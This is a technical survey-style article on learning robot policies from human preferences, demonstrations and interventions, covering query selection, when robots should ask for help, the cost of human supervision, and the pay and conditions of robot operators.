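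To study how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a grid. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these answers better than the summed-reward model, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing gave 0.69. This result favours the regret model, but it doesn't show that people calculate regret, since both models leave much of the variation unexplained.

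The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, learning with the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often. With 181 or more, both models always reached it, though the regret model usually did slightly better. These results include a second batch of answers that the researchers collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than acting at random. The regret model is harder to use in practice because it needs estimates of V* for a reward function that the program is still learning, and these are much harder to get for a robot with cameras than on a small grid.

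If people do judge by regret, a program that fits summed rewards to their answers learns an advantage for each step instead of a reward, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out. This is because regret is minus the sum of the advantages under the best policy. An exact advantage function would still lead to the best behaviour, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less. But the comparisons don't determine the zero point, so even a small constant error can again reward the agent for prolonging or shortening an episode.

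The regret model also assumes that the person imagines an ideal agent taking over at the end of the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that people's preferences depend on what they believe the agent can do, and that simple interventions can change these beliefs. For example, a plug hovering over the socket looks promising to someone who expects a clean insertion, but not to someone who knows the arm usually jams there. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies. Telling annotators what the agent can currently do may therefore be an easy way to improve their answers.

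### How well simulated teachers predict results with people

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the perfect simulated teacher with a crowd of 2,033 people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The table shows average scores during training, where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward.

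| Task | People, up to step 190,000 | Simulated, up to step 190,000 | People, afterwards | Simulated, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The simulated teacher predicted the results with people well until the last round of questions, at step 190,000, and overestimated them after that. Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggle to guide the agent once its behaviour is close to the target. The 310,000 further steps of training without new answers may also have contributed. During that time, the agent could move into behaviour that no teacher had judged, where the reward model trained on people's answers may have been less accurate.

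The first round allows a cleaner comparison because everyone judged the same clips. In that round, the crowd's labels led to better policies than the simulated ones in all three tasks. For example, the walking scores were 0.87 with the crowd's labels and 0.69 with the simulated ones. The crowd often declared ties, while the simulated teacher never did, which fits the success of the indifferent teacher in *B-Pref*.

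In that round, the crowd's label matched the simulated one for 71% of pairs in standing, 75% in walking and 58% in running. Random errors can't explain so many mismatches. If each person erred independently 30% of the time, a majority vote of 50 people would pick the wrong clip in only about one in a thousand pairs. Some mismatches come from ties, and the rest suggest that people judged the clips by different standards from the benchmark's reward. The robot that people had taught to "walk" was running by the end of training.

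Agreement among people was also a poor guide to which labels to keep. When Metcalf and colleagues trained only on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, walking scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for a random selection. Running improved slightly, from 1.01 to 1.08, which was within the normal variation. Selecting for agreement probably favours easy pairs, from which the reward model learns little. Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst scores in all three tasks, so the useful pairs seem to be those with intermediate agreement.

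These experiments used one learning algorithm and only the perfect teacher, so they don't show whether tests with simulated teachers rank competing algorithms correctly, or whether *B-Pref*'s imperfect teachers resemble people more closely. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts those imperfect teachers to test how well its method works with imperfect feedback.

Few researchers check their results with non-experts. Of the 45 studies in Muslimani and Taylor's survey, 22 had tested their methods on outsiders, and only about nine of those (41%) included non-experts. None of the 22 described their participants in enough detail to show whom the results apply to. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* reports that in October 2026 most robotics research on preferences still used a true reward function in place of human answers because of their cost.

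## How much feedback is needed and when to ask for it

Human answers are expensive, so it matters how much an agent gains from each additional one. When the agent asks also matters, because an answer about something it already does well adds little.

### The first label counts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents with deep networks on comparisons made by people or a simulated teacher. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons from the simulated teacher did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. In seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons per game gave mixed results, and the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result from human feedback comes from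 a single run.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip with 900 of their own comparisons, and PEBBLE later did so with 50. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

Spreading the questions over training was important. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of questions each time the number of training steps doubled, so each doubling received about the same number of comparisons. When they asked all the questions at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

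### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, October 2026) gives the most detailed figures for demonstrations. Cowling trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones, using an arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. Each smaller set of demonstrations was part of the larger ones, and every policy faced the same ten ball placements with a 30-second limit. The study includes 1,340 scored attempts.

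ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained vision-language-action models. The table shows success rates in per cent, most of them measured over 40 attempts.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 28 | 45 | 93 | 88 |
| π0.5 | 40 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 10 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

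ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100, a gain of about one percentage point per additional demonstration. The next 100 could add at most 7.5 points, or 0.075 each, because the success rate was already 92.5%. With those 100 added, the success rate fell by 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

π0.5 gained 30 points from its first 13 additional demonstrations, or 2.3 points each, and then only 2.5 points from the next 175. It reached 70% with 25 demonstrations. Drawing a straight line between ACT's results at 50 and 100 puts ACT at 70% with about 76, so at that level pretraining saved roughly 50 demonstrations. With 100 or more, π0.5 had no measurable advantage.

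These plateaus don't prove that more data had stopped helping, because the larger data sets may have needed longer training. Cowling trained each kind of policy for the same number of steps whatever the size of the data set, so ACT trained on each frame 130 times with 12 demonstrations but only 8 times with 200. For π0.5, the number fell from 31 to 2. The measurements are also noisy. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the ten placements, the two scores differed by two successes on average. ACT's lead over π0.5 at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be due to chance, or to the different lighting on the test days.

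Other choices mattered as much as the number of demonstrations. The operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds at the start of the recordings, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to do the same. It failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle time from the same recordings, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200 attempts, which explains most of its decline after 50 demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts when Cowling retrained the whole part of the network that produces actions, but in only 4 of 110 when training changed only a small set of added weights. Recording hundreds more demonstrations might not fix problems like these.

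Cowling also recorded where each attempt failed. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed the gripper beside the ball. With 50, it reached the ball in 47 of 60 attempts but often lost its grip. Each further demonstration showed the whole approach, although the policy could already do most of it. Help with the grasp alone might have taken less human time, but the program would need to detect when to request it.

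### Asking where reward models disagree

For comparisons, Christiano and colleagues select questions by disagreement:

1. Three reward models train on different random samples of the answers so far.
2. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see.
3. Each model predicts which clip in each pair the person will prefer.
4. The person sees the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

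Suppose the three models give the first clip of a pair probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is 0.107, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict a toss-up, at 0.5, the variance is zero and an answer would probably improve the models little.

Choosing by disagreement has saved disappointingly little feedback compared with random selection. It made performance worse in some of Christiano and colleagues' tests, and later studies often found only a marginal benefit. One weakness is that the models can make the same mistake because they train on overlapping sets of answers. If all three assign a 95% probability to people preferring a plug resting against the faceplate, the variance is again zero, and the person may never get the chance to correct them.

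### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason, which is that the program draws its clips from a store that includes old behaviour. Suppose the arm now reaches the socket reliably but jams the plug. The reward models may disagree most about wild swings from early in training. An answer about those swings makes the reward model more accurate overall but doesn't help the arm stop jamming the plug.

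In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, a point had to move to a goal on a plane, and the training used eight comparisons in total. Random selection and selection by disagreement both mostly picked movements outside the area the current policy visited. In three simulated walking and running tasks, the clips that PEBBLE selected by disagreement were also unlikely under its current policy.

They support the argument with a bound on the error in the critic's estimates, averaged over the states and actions of the current policy:

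average error in Q ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the reward model on those states and actions, and α is the error the critic adds when it learns from the predicted rewards. Reward errors for states and actions the policy never visits don't appear in the bound. But the bound covers only the current policy, so it can't show whether another policy would do better.

The QPA method selects pairs at random from recent episodes (the last ten in most tasks). It also draws half of each training batch for the critic from those episodes and cuts every labeled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, which selected pairs by disagreement. A simulated teacher labeled the pairs, and each figure is the average return over five runs.

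| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

In Walker-walk, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE with 150. In Quadruped-run, it did about as well with 600 as PEBBLE did with 1,000. The runs varied widely, and QPA's other two changes account for part of the gain. However, changing only how questions are selected clearly improved PEBBLE on the three tasks where Hu and colleagues tested this.

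The value of one more comparison can also fall or rise as feedback accumulates. In Walker-walk, QPA gained 3.3 points of return per comparison between 60 and 100 comparisons, and 1.2 between 100 and 150. In Humanoid-stand, the first 5,000 comparisons achieved almost nothing and gave little sign that the next 5,000 would bring the agent close to the level reached with the true reward.

Recent clips do catch an agent that is confident and wrong, because they show its current behavior. If the arm always rests the plug against the faceplate, the person will see that. But both clips in a pair may then show the same thing, so the person's answer will provide little information. Hu and colleagues tried drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole history instead, and performance declined. However, their simulated teacher could detect tiny differences in reward that people can't.

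Later methods try to show people clips that differ more. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs with clearly distinct movements, so that people can compare them easily, and uses the answers to guide exploration. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of agents instead of one and tests this with as few as 4 to 20 comparisons in navigation tasks. Some methods still use uncertainty, such as *UBP2*, which uses it to guide the agent's exploration.

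### Takeovers on a budget

To spare the operator constant watching, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot request help, based on two estimates.

Novelty measures how unfamiliar a state is. Several policies train on different random samples of the person's actions, and novelty is the variance of the actions they propose. Familiar states can also be difficult, such as the last few millimetres before the socket, so the method estimates risk as well:

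risk(s,a) = 1 − Q(s,a)

Here Q is the discounted probability that the robot will reach the goal. A critic learns it with the usual update, using a reward of 1 for success. If Q is 0.3, the risk is 0.7.

The user sets a budget α, the share of steps at which the robot may request help. The program sets a novelty threshold and a risk threshold so that a share α of the states the robot has visited lies above each one. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, 100 exceed each threshold. Crossing either one triggers a request, so the total can approach 2%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

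The person keeps control until the risk is below the median for the visited states and the robot's proposed action is closer to the person's than it is on average. Because these conditions are stricter than the one for a takeover, control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that threads a ring over a peg. Its policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Without either novelty or risk, it succeeded in 49. Successful training episodes averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 1.49 and 20.3 with HG-DAgger. The better policy therefore also had more human data per episode.

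Whether this saves effort depends on what an interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

burden = number of takeovers × (switching delay + length of a takeover)

If switching takes L steps, the burden per episode is 0.88·L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49·L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if L is above about 38. These formulas leave out monitoring time. With HG-DAgger, the person also had to watch the roughly 97 steps per episode that the robot controlled.

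The advantage is clearer when one person supervises several robots. Ten participants looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and participants found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, an earlier method that requests help when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and participants found 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and had no time for the game, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. These comparisons don't include random requests at the same rate, so they don't show how much the two estimates improve on a fixed schedule.

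A budget also fixes how often the robot requests help, regardless of how much danger it is in. Suppose a poor policy has a risk of 0.9 or more in a tenth of all states. With a budget of α = 0.01, the risk threshold triggers a request in only the riskiest tenth of those states.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method depends on accurate estimates of both uncertainty and risk. *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator in which the uncertainty estimate failed. A car was heading in a dangerous direction, but a method that relies on disagreement among policies gave a low probability of requesting help. After a few visits to a dangerous area, the policies may agree on what to do there and still be wrong. A risk estimate should catch this, but only if the critic has learned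 that such states lead to failure.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports a similar mismatch when the car ahead turned suddenly and the person thought help was necessary. It also criticises preset thresholds because they don't adapt as the policy changes. Its method learns when to request help by imitating people's decisions to intervene.

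### Asking when progress stalls

A program can also ignore the agent's confidence and look at its results. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called SPARQ. It tracks the change in a measure of progress, ΔJ, such as the average return or the distance to the goal. The program requests an action from the person if

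ΔJ < −ε, or progress has not improved for P steps

provided that some of the budget remains and that enough steps have passed since the last request. This enforced pause prevents a burst of requests about the same problem. Each request also subtracts a small cost from the agent's reward.

This trigger's timing resembles that of people's takeovers in the Q-OIL study. It can also detect when an agent is confident but wrong, as long as the error stops the agent's progress. But it depends on a good measure of progress. If the measure is the distance to the socket, lifting a jammed plug to realign it counts as a setback and triggers an unnecessary request, while sliding the plug along the faceplate towards the holes counts as progress. The pause can also leave the agent without help if a new problem appears soon after a request.

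The only test used a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. The table shows the results after 50,000 training steps. The last column is the return minus the cost of the requests.

| When the program asks | Success (%) | Share of budget used (%) | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61 | 0 | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100 | 26.6 | 198.4 |
| At random | 100 | 12.6 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100 | 13.2 | 192.4 |

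SPARQ made half as many requests as asking at every step, but asking at random took slightly fewer and achieved the same success. SPARQ also had the lowest return after costs of the three schedules that used feedback. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task is so simple that many moments are equally good times to ask. The program that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, which suggests that attempts lasted little more than one step. With so few moments to choose from, the experiment can't show whether SPARQ's timing is useful. Muraleedharan and Anamika report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but they had not yet studied how results vary between repeated runs.

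### Training a gate on people's feedback

AGSA, the method of Xue and colleagues, trains a second agent to decide when to call the person. This gate has two actions, leaving the learner in control (0) or calling the person (1), and it learns a value for each. It calls the person if

Q_gate(s,1) > Q_gate(s,0)

After each call, the person does three things:

1. They say whether the situation was worth interrupting them for.
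2. They take control for a fixed number of steps, four in most of the experiments.
3. They say whether this stretch of control went better than their previous one.

A reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from the comparisons. The gate's reward combines the person's verdict on the call with this model's predictions, so the gate learns to account for what happens after a call. The learner gets RLIF's penalty for the step before a call but, unlike in RLIF, it doesn't train on the person's actions, so it can't learn bad habits from clumsy driving.

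Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator. They added random delays to the controls and sped up the simulation to make mistakes more likely. AGSA needed the person's attention for 7,900 of 20,000 steps, about 60% less than RLIF, which needed someone to watch throughout. AGSA's policy succeeded on 40% of new routes, compared with 19% for RLIF. A gate based on disagreement among policies needed attention for 17,300 steps, and its policy never succeeded. However, that policy learned by imitation, so the gate may not be the only reason it failed.

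AGSA's trained policy averaged 5.8 safety violations per test drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's, although it may have had more opportunities for violations because it drove further. The length of takeovers also mattered. In a simulated hopping task, extending takeovers from four steps to ten reduced the average score from 94 to 31.

The gate can be confident and wrong too, and people directly judge its decisions only when it calls them. If a dangerous position accounts for 2% of 20,000 steps and the gate never calls there, the person would see none of those 400 steps. If the program also called at a random 1% of all steps, the person would see the position about four times, with 200 additional interruptions.

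## Counting the cost of human supervision

An extra 200 interruptions add little work if the person is already watching the robot, but a lot if each one pulls them away from something else. Most published figures don't show which is the case. Researchers who study preferences count comparisons, those who study imitation count demonstrations, and those who study takeovers report an intervention rate or minutes of control. A program can log all of these automatically. It is less likely to log the time a person spends watching without touching the controls, putting the parts back after a failed attempt, waiting for the next question, practising with the controller or working out what a second robot is doing.

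All of these fit into one sum:

cost = Σ (quantity × time per unit × hourly wage)

For demonstrations, the quantity includes recordings that the operator throws away, and the time per unit includes setting up the scene again. For monitoring, the quantity is the number of training runs, and the time per unit is the full length of a run. Corrections made during monitoring need no separate entry, because that would count the same time twice. Wages can differ between items, since steering two robot arms takes more skill than comparing two clips.

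Fatigue doesn't need its own entry either, because it changes the other numbers. A tired operator takes longer over each demonstration and spoils more of them. If fatigue raises the error rate on comparisons from 10% to 20%, 1.8 times as many answers are needed, according to the formula for random errors in an earlier section.

### The human time behind one memory card

Luo and colleagues describe HIL-SERL in enough detail to fill in most of the supervision cost calculation for inserting a memory card. They usually record 20 to 30 demonstrations, so the table uses 25 as an estimate.

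| Item | Quantity | Time each | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the success classifier | 1 session | 5 minutes | 5.0 |
| Demonstrations | 25 | 10 seconds | 4.2 |
| Watched training | 1 run | 90 minutes | 90.0 |
| All items | | | 99.2 |

If one person watches throughout, watching and correcting take up 91% of the human time. (This task had only 20 demonstrations, which shortens the total by less than a minute.)

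The arm took 32,000 steps at ten per second, which is about 53 minutes of movement. If the operator was in control for a fifth of that, or 11 minutes, halving the corrections would spare them about 5 minutes of steering. They would spend that time watching instead, so their total would still be 99 minutes. If they could leave whenever they weren't needed, the job would take about 20 minutes of their time, and halving the corrections would save more than a quarter of that.

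Giving fewer corrections can even increase the time spent on supervision. If the arm then needs ten more minutes of training, somebody has to watch it for ten more minutes. When an operator must stay anyway, a correction takes almost no additional time, so it makes sense to give as many as help the arm learn. The methods in the previous section that limit requests are worthwhile mainly when the operator has something else to do.

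The 99 minutes don't include choosing the cameras, learning to steer or testing the result. The 100 test attempts took 8 minutes at 4.8 seconds each, excluding resets, nearly as long as the demonstrations and classifier examples combined.

### Resets

During the other 37 minutes of training, the arm moved back to its starting position, paused or waited for the computer. A script did the resets on this task, but a person did them on others. The table compares total training time with the time the robot spent acting, which is calculated from the number of steps.

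| Task | Training (minutes) | Robot acting (minutes) | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 90 | 53 | scripted |
| Cable clipping | 75 | 47 | by hand |
| Car dashboard | 120 | 60 | by hand |
| Timing belt | 360 | 180 | by hand |
| Jenga | 75 | 17 | by hand |

Each attempt at the timing belt task lasts at most 200 steps, so somebody reset the belt at least 540 times over the task's 108,000 steps.

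The Jenga task shows how misleading an intervention rate can be. The operator never corrected the robot, so the rate was zero. But training took 10,000 steps and each attempt lasted 20, so somebody restored the scene by hand and judged the result about 500 times. For such a task, a device that resets the scene, like the ones the AWAC researchers built, would save more human time than any improvement in how the robot asks for help.

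### When two robots need help at once

If a robot rarely needs help, its operator can supervise several, which reduces the labor per robot. Suppose each of several plug-inserting arms works alone for 9 minutes on average and then needs 1 minute of help. Each arm occupies the operator 10% of the time, so one person could serve ten without delays only if no two ever needed help at once. In practice, some jams will overlap. If one arm jams 20 seconds after another, it waits 40 seconds for the operator to finish, and an arm that jams in the meantime waits for both to be fixed.

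Queueing theory has a standard formula for N machines that share one repairer. The probability that n of them are waiting for help or receiving it is

P(n) = P(0) · N!/(N − n)! · (h/a)ⁿ

where h is the average time a robot needs help and a is the average time it works alone. P(0) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the operator is busy for a share 1 − P(0) of the time. The formula assumes that both times vary at random and that robots get stuck independently. With h = 1 and a = 9 minutes, it gives the following results.

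| Arms | Operator busy (%) | Average wait per request | Arms working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 seconds | 1.8 |
| 4 | 39 | 21 seconds | 3.5 |
| 10 | 83 | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 minutes | 9.0 |

When one person supervises two robot arms, the arms rarely need help at the same time. With ten, a stuck arm waits twice as long for help as the help takes. Going from ten arms to twenty adds only 1.5 working arms on average, because each minute of help yields nine minutes of work, so one person can keep at most nine arms working.

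Switching attention between arms lengthens the wait. If the operator needs 15 seconds to understand each new situation, the average wait with ten arms rises from 2 to 3.4 minutes. Learning shortens the wait. If the policy improves until each arm works alone for 18 minutes, the average falls to about 45 seconds.

About 60 people in Manila already monitor shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo around the clock, and the robots' maker has installed them in over 300 convenience stores, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, which quotes the news site Rest of World. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipino teleoperators fuel Japan's retail AI boom* reports that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each person manages up to 50 of them. If each robot needed help for 4% of its working time, 50 robots would occupy two people continuously,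 so the 4% may refer to items handled rather than to time, or 50 may be a rare peak. With three equal shifts and one robot per store, each person would look after about 15 robots and, if each robot needed help 4% of the time, would be busy about 60% of the time.

### Which robot to help first

When several robots are waiting, somebody has to choose between them, and the choice also affects what the robots learn. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this for fleets in which all robots share one policy. The policy trains on every correction, so helping one robot also teaches the others. At each step, the program assigns people as follows:

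1. It gives every robot a priority score based on its state and the current policy.
2. It leaves each person with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if that robot still has high priority.
3. It sends anyone who is free to the unassisted robot with the highest score. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if somebody is available.

The researchers' own scoring rule gives first priority to robots that can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to robots at risk of failing. Early in training, though, the rule leaves fallen robots on the ground, because they would soon fall again under a poor policy and people's time is better spent on corrections that improve it.

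To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues define

return on human effort = (M/N) · total reward / (1 + time people spend helping)

for M people and N robots. The 1 only prevents division by zero. In their experiments, each success earns a reward of 1 and the unit of time is 100 steps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 5,000 tasks in 10,000 steps. If the supervisors spend 20,000 steps helping in total, the score is 0.1 × 5,000/201 = 2.5. If all ten are busy throughout, they spend 100,000 steps and the score is 0.5.

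An employer would pay ten people for 10,000 steps in either case. The measure counts only the time people spend helping robots, so it treats waiting for a request as free. It also contains the factor M, so hiring ten more people who do nothing would double the score. It therefore measures how much the robots achieve relative to each supervisor's workload, which is useful for judging strain but not for estimating payroll.

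In simulation, the team tested 100 robots with 10 supervisors on two walking tasks and on turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their rule completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. These included assigning people at random, helping only robots that needed a reset, and a version of ThriftyDAgger adapted to fleets. The lead was smaller on the cube task because the robots were still so bad at it that they mostly dropped the cube again after a prompt reset.

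The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs that switched between robots and assessed each situation instantly. In a test on real robots, two people supervised four arms that pushed cubes. Each person helped an arm by choosing its pushes with a keyboard over the internet, or by resetting the cube if it had hit the edge or moved out of reach. The rule still performed best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from exact simulated states. People also choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices can look uncertain when it doesn't need help. Each person also had only two arms to look after instead of ten, so there was less room for better allocation to improve the results.

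### Human workload as the robot improves

A robot that keeps learning after deployment should need less and less help. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) tracked this in *Robot Learning on the Job* with a system called Sirius. A person watches the robot and takes over whenever it seems about to fail, so that together they always complete the task. Meanwhile, a new policy trains on data from earlier rounds, then controls the robot in the next round.

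The training is weighted behaviour cloning. Corrections get half the total weight, and the last 15 robot actions before each takeover get none, because the operator took about 2 seconds to react to a mistake. After three rounds, the policy succeeded more often by itself than policies from the alternative methods on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods).

Liu and colleagues measure workload as the share of steps under human control. This share fell from round to round on all four tasks, and by the third round the gear-inserting robot worked alone most of the time. But each round lasted until the number of correction steps reached a third of the number of steps in the original demonstrations. The amount of correction per round was therefore fixed, so the share fell because the rounds got longer. With 3,000 correction steps per round, for example, a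 share of 30% means a round of 10,000 steps, and a share of 10% means a round of 30,000. The operator steers for the same number of steps in both rounds but has to supervise the second for three times as long.

The robot also completes more tasks in the longer round, so corrections per task fall, but monitoring time per task falls only if the robot gets faster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system still needs constant monitoring and that the share of interventions is a simplistic measure of workload. They had only one operator per task, whose skill and tolerance for risk may have influenced the results.

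Most of that monitoring produced little useful training data. In the simulated nut assembly task, the system had collected over 3,000 attempts by the third round. A policy trained on only 500 of them, chosen by discarding those with the fewest interventions first, performed at least as well as one trained on them all. But someone still had to watch the uneventful attempts in case the robot failed.

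### Time and effort for different kinds of feedback

The time per judgment depends on how much of the surrounding work one counts. In the 2017 comparison experiments, people needed three to five seconds per comparison. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, a session took 1 to 1.5 hours. If a session covered both of a participant's runs, with 40 or 48 comparisons per run, each comparison took roughly 40 to 70 seconds of the participant's time. Instructions, replays and waiting for the agent to train probably account for much of the difference.

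Choosing questions carefully can make the person wait longer for each one. Bıyık describes a method that picks the comparison expected to reveal most about the person's preferences, which made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. But the program has to solve an optimisation problem before each question. His group therefore developed a version that selects a varied batch of questions at once, which greatly reduces the computing time.

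Comparisons also take longer when the clips are long. In the memory card task, a demonstration takes about 10 seconds of steering, while comparing two attempts of the same length takes 20 seconds of watching. Comments in ordinary language save some of this time because the person needs to watch only one attempt. Bıyık reports that robots learned almost twice as fast from comments as from comparisons in elapsed time.

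A minute of correction may not be worth the same as a minute of demonstration, since Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that people's actions fell further short of the best available action in corrections than in demonstrations. But corrections cover situations that demonstrations miss, so their price per minute is a poor measure of their value.

None of these times measures how tiring the work is. Researchers can ask people to rate their mental effort and frustration in a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, or give them a second task and see how much attention they have left. The ThriftyDAgger study used its card game as the second task, and participants had no time to play it when they used HG-DAgger. That result reflects the time they spent monitoring, which a count of corrections would have left out.

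### Pay and conditions of robot operators

The wage is probably the most variable number in the calculation. In 2024, Tesla offered $25.25 to $48 an hour to people who would spend more than seven hours a day in a motion-capture suit and a virtual reality headset, according to Autoblog's *Wanted* (2024). Applicants had to be able to tolerate disorientation and motion sickness. Outsource Accelerator reports that the operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, which is less than $2 an hour for a 160-hour month. The 99 minutes of human time for the memory card would cost between $42 and $79 at Tesla's rates and about $3 at Manila's, although neither job requires quite the same skills as the memory card task.

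The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Encord, a San Francisco company that sells recordings of people operating robot arms. Encord plans to open a centre in California where hundreds of operators will step in when robots fail. Once it knows where the robots fail, it plans to move the work abroad or to the Midwest. Tutor Intelligence, another company, collects data from 100 robots with operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston.

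The work is repetitive. One Encord operator, Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each attempt he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He says the repetition can cause some discomfort. In another room, a colleague scatters batteries and pens over a desk, walks back to the controls and has the robot tidy them up.

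A trainer's eight-hour day at a training centre in the Chinese province of Hubei produces about three and a half hours of usable recordings, according to the Gansu government's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (March 2026). Corrected movements and repeated trials take up the rest. At that rate, one usable hour costs 2.3 hours of wages, or about $110 at the top of Tesla's pay range. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 per hour of data. The comparison mixes figures from three employers, but it suggests that operators' wages may be a small part of what a buyer pays. The price also has to cover robots, premises, checking and profit.

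Some of the discarded recordings might be worth keeping. When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the recording because clients typically don't want mistakes. That makes sense if they intend to train a policy to imitate the recordings, but a client who wanted to train a critic would be paying for hours of work and losing the examples that show which movements cause a spill.

Collecting robot training data in China takes a lot of labour. The country has more than 40 state-owned centres where people operate robots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes one company that reportedly employs hundreds of young people in headsets and exoskeletons to fold clothes, stack blocks, and open and close microwave doors hundreds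 of times. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that every robot at the largest centre, in Beijing, has its own trainer.

Recording people without a robot costs less in equipment. Workers in Los Angeles received $80 for filming two hours of their own chores. But such videos don't capture the forces a robot hand needs, and not all of them are usable. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one data company could use only about half of what its contractors sent in.

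In China, some freelancers wear motion sensors while they wash dishes or fold clothes. Hindustan Times' *China’s new robot-training jobs pay up to $900 a month*, which relays an October 2026 report in the South China Morning Post, mentions a student who earned 120 yuan ($18) for a day shift and a worker with a daily target of 160 recordings. Many reportedly quit within weeks. High turnover raises the cost of training operators, which few published figures include. If someone takes a week to learn the job and leaves after four weeks, a quarter of their wages went to training.

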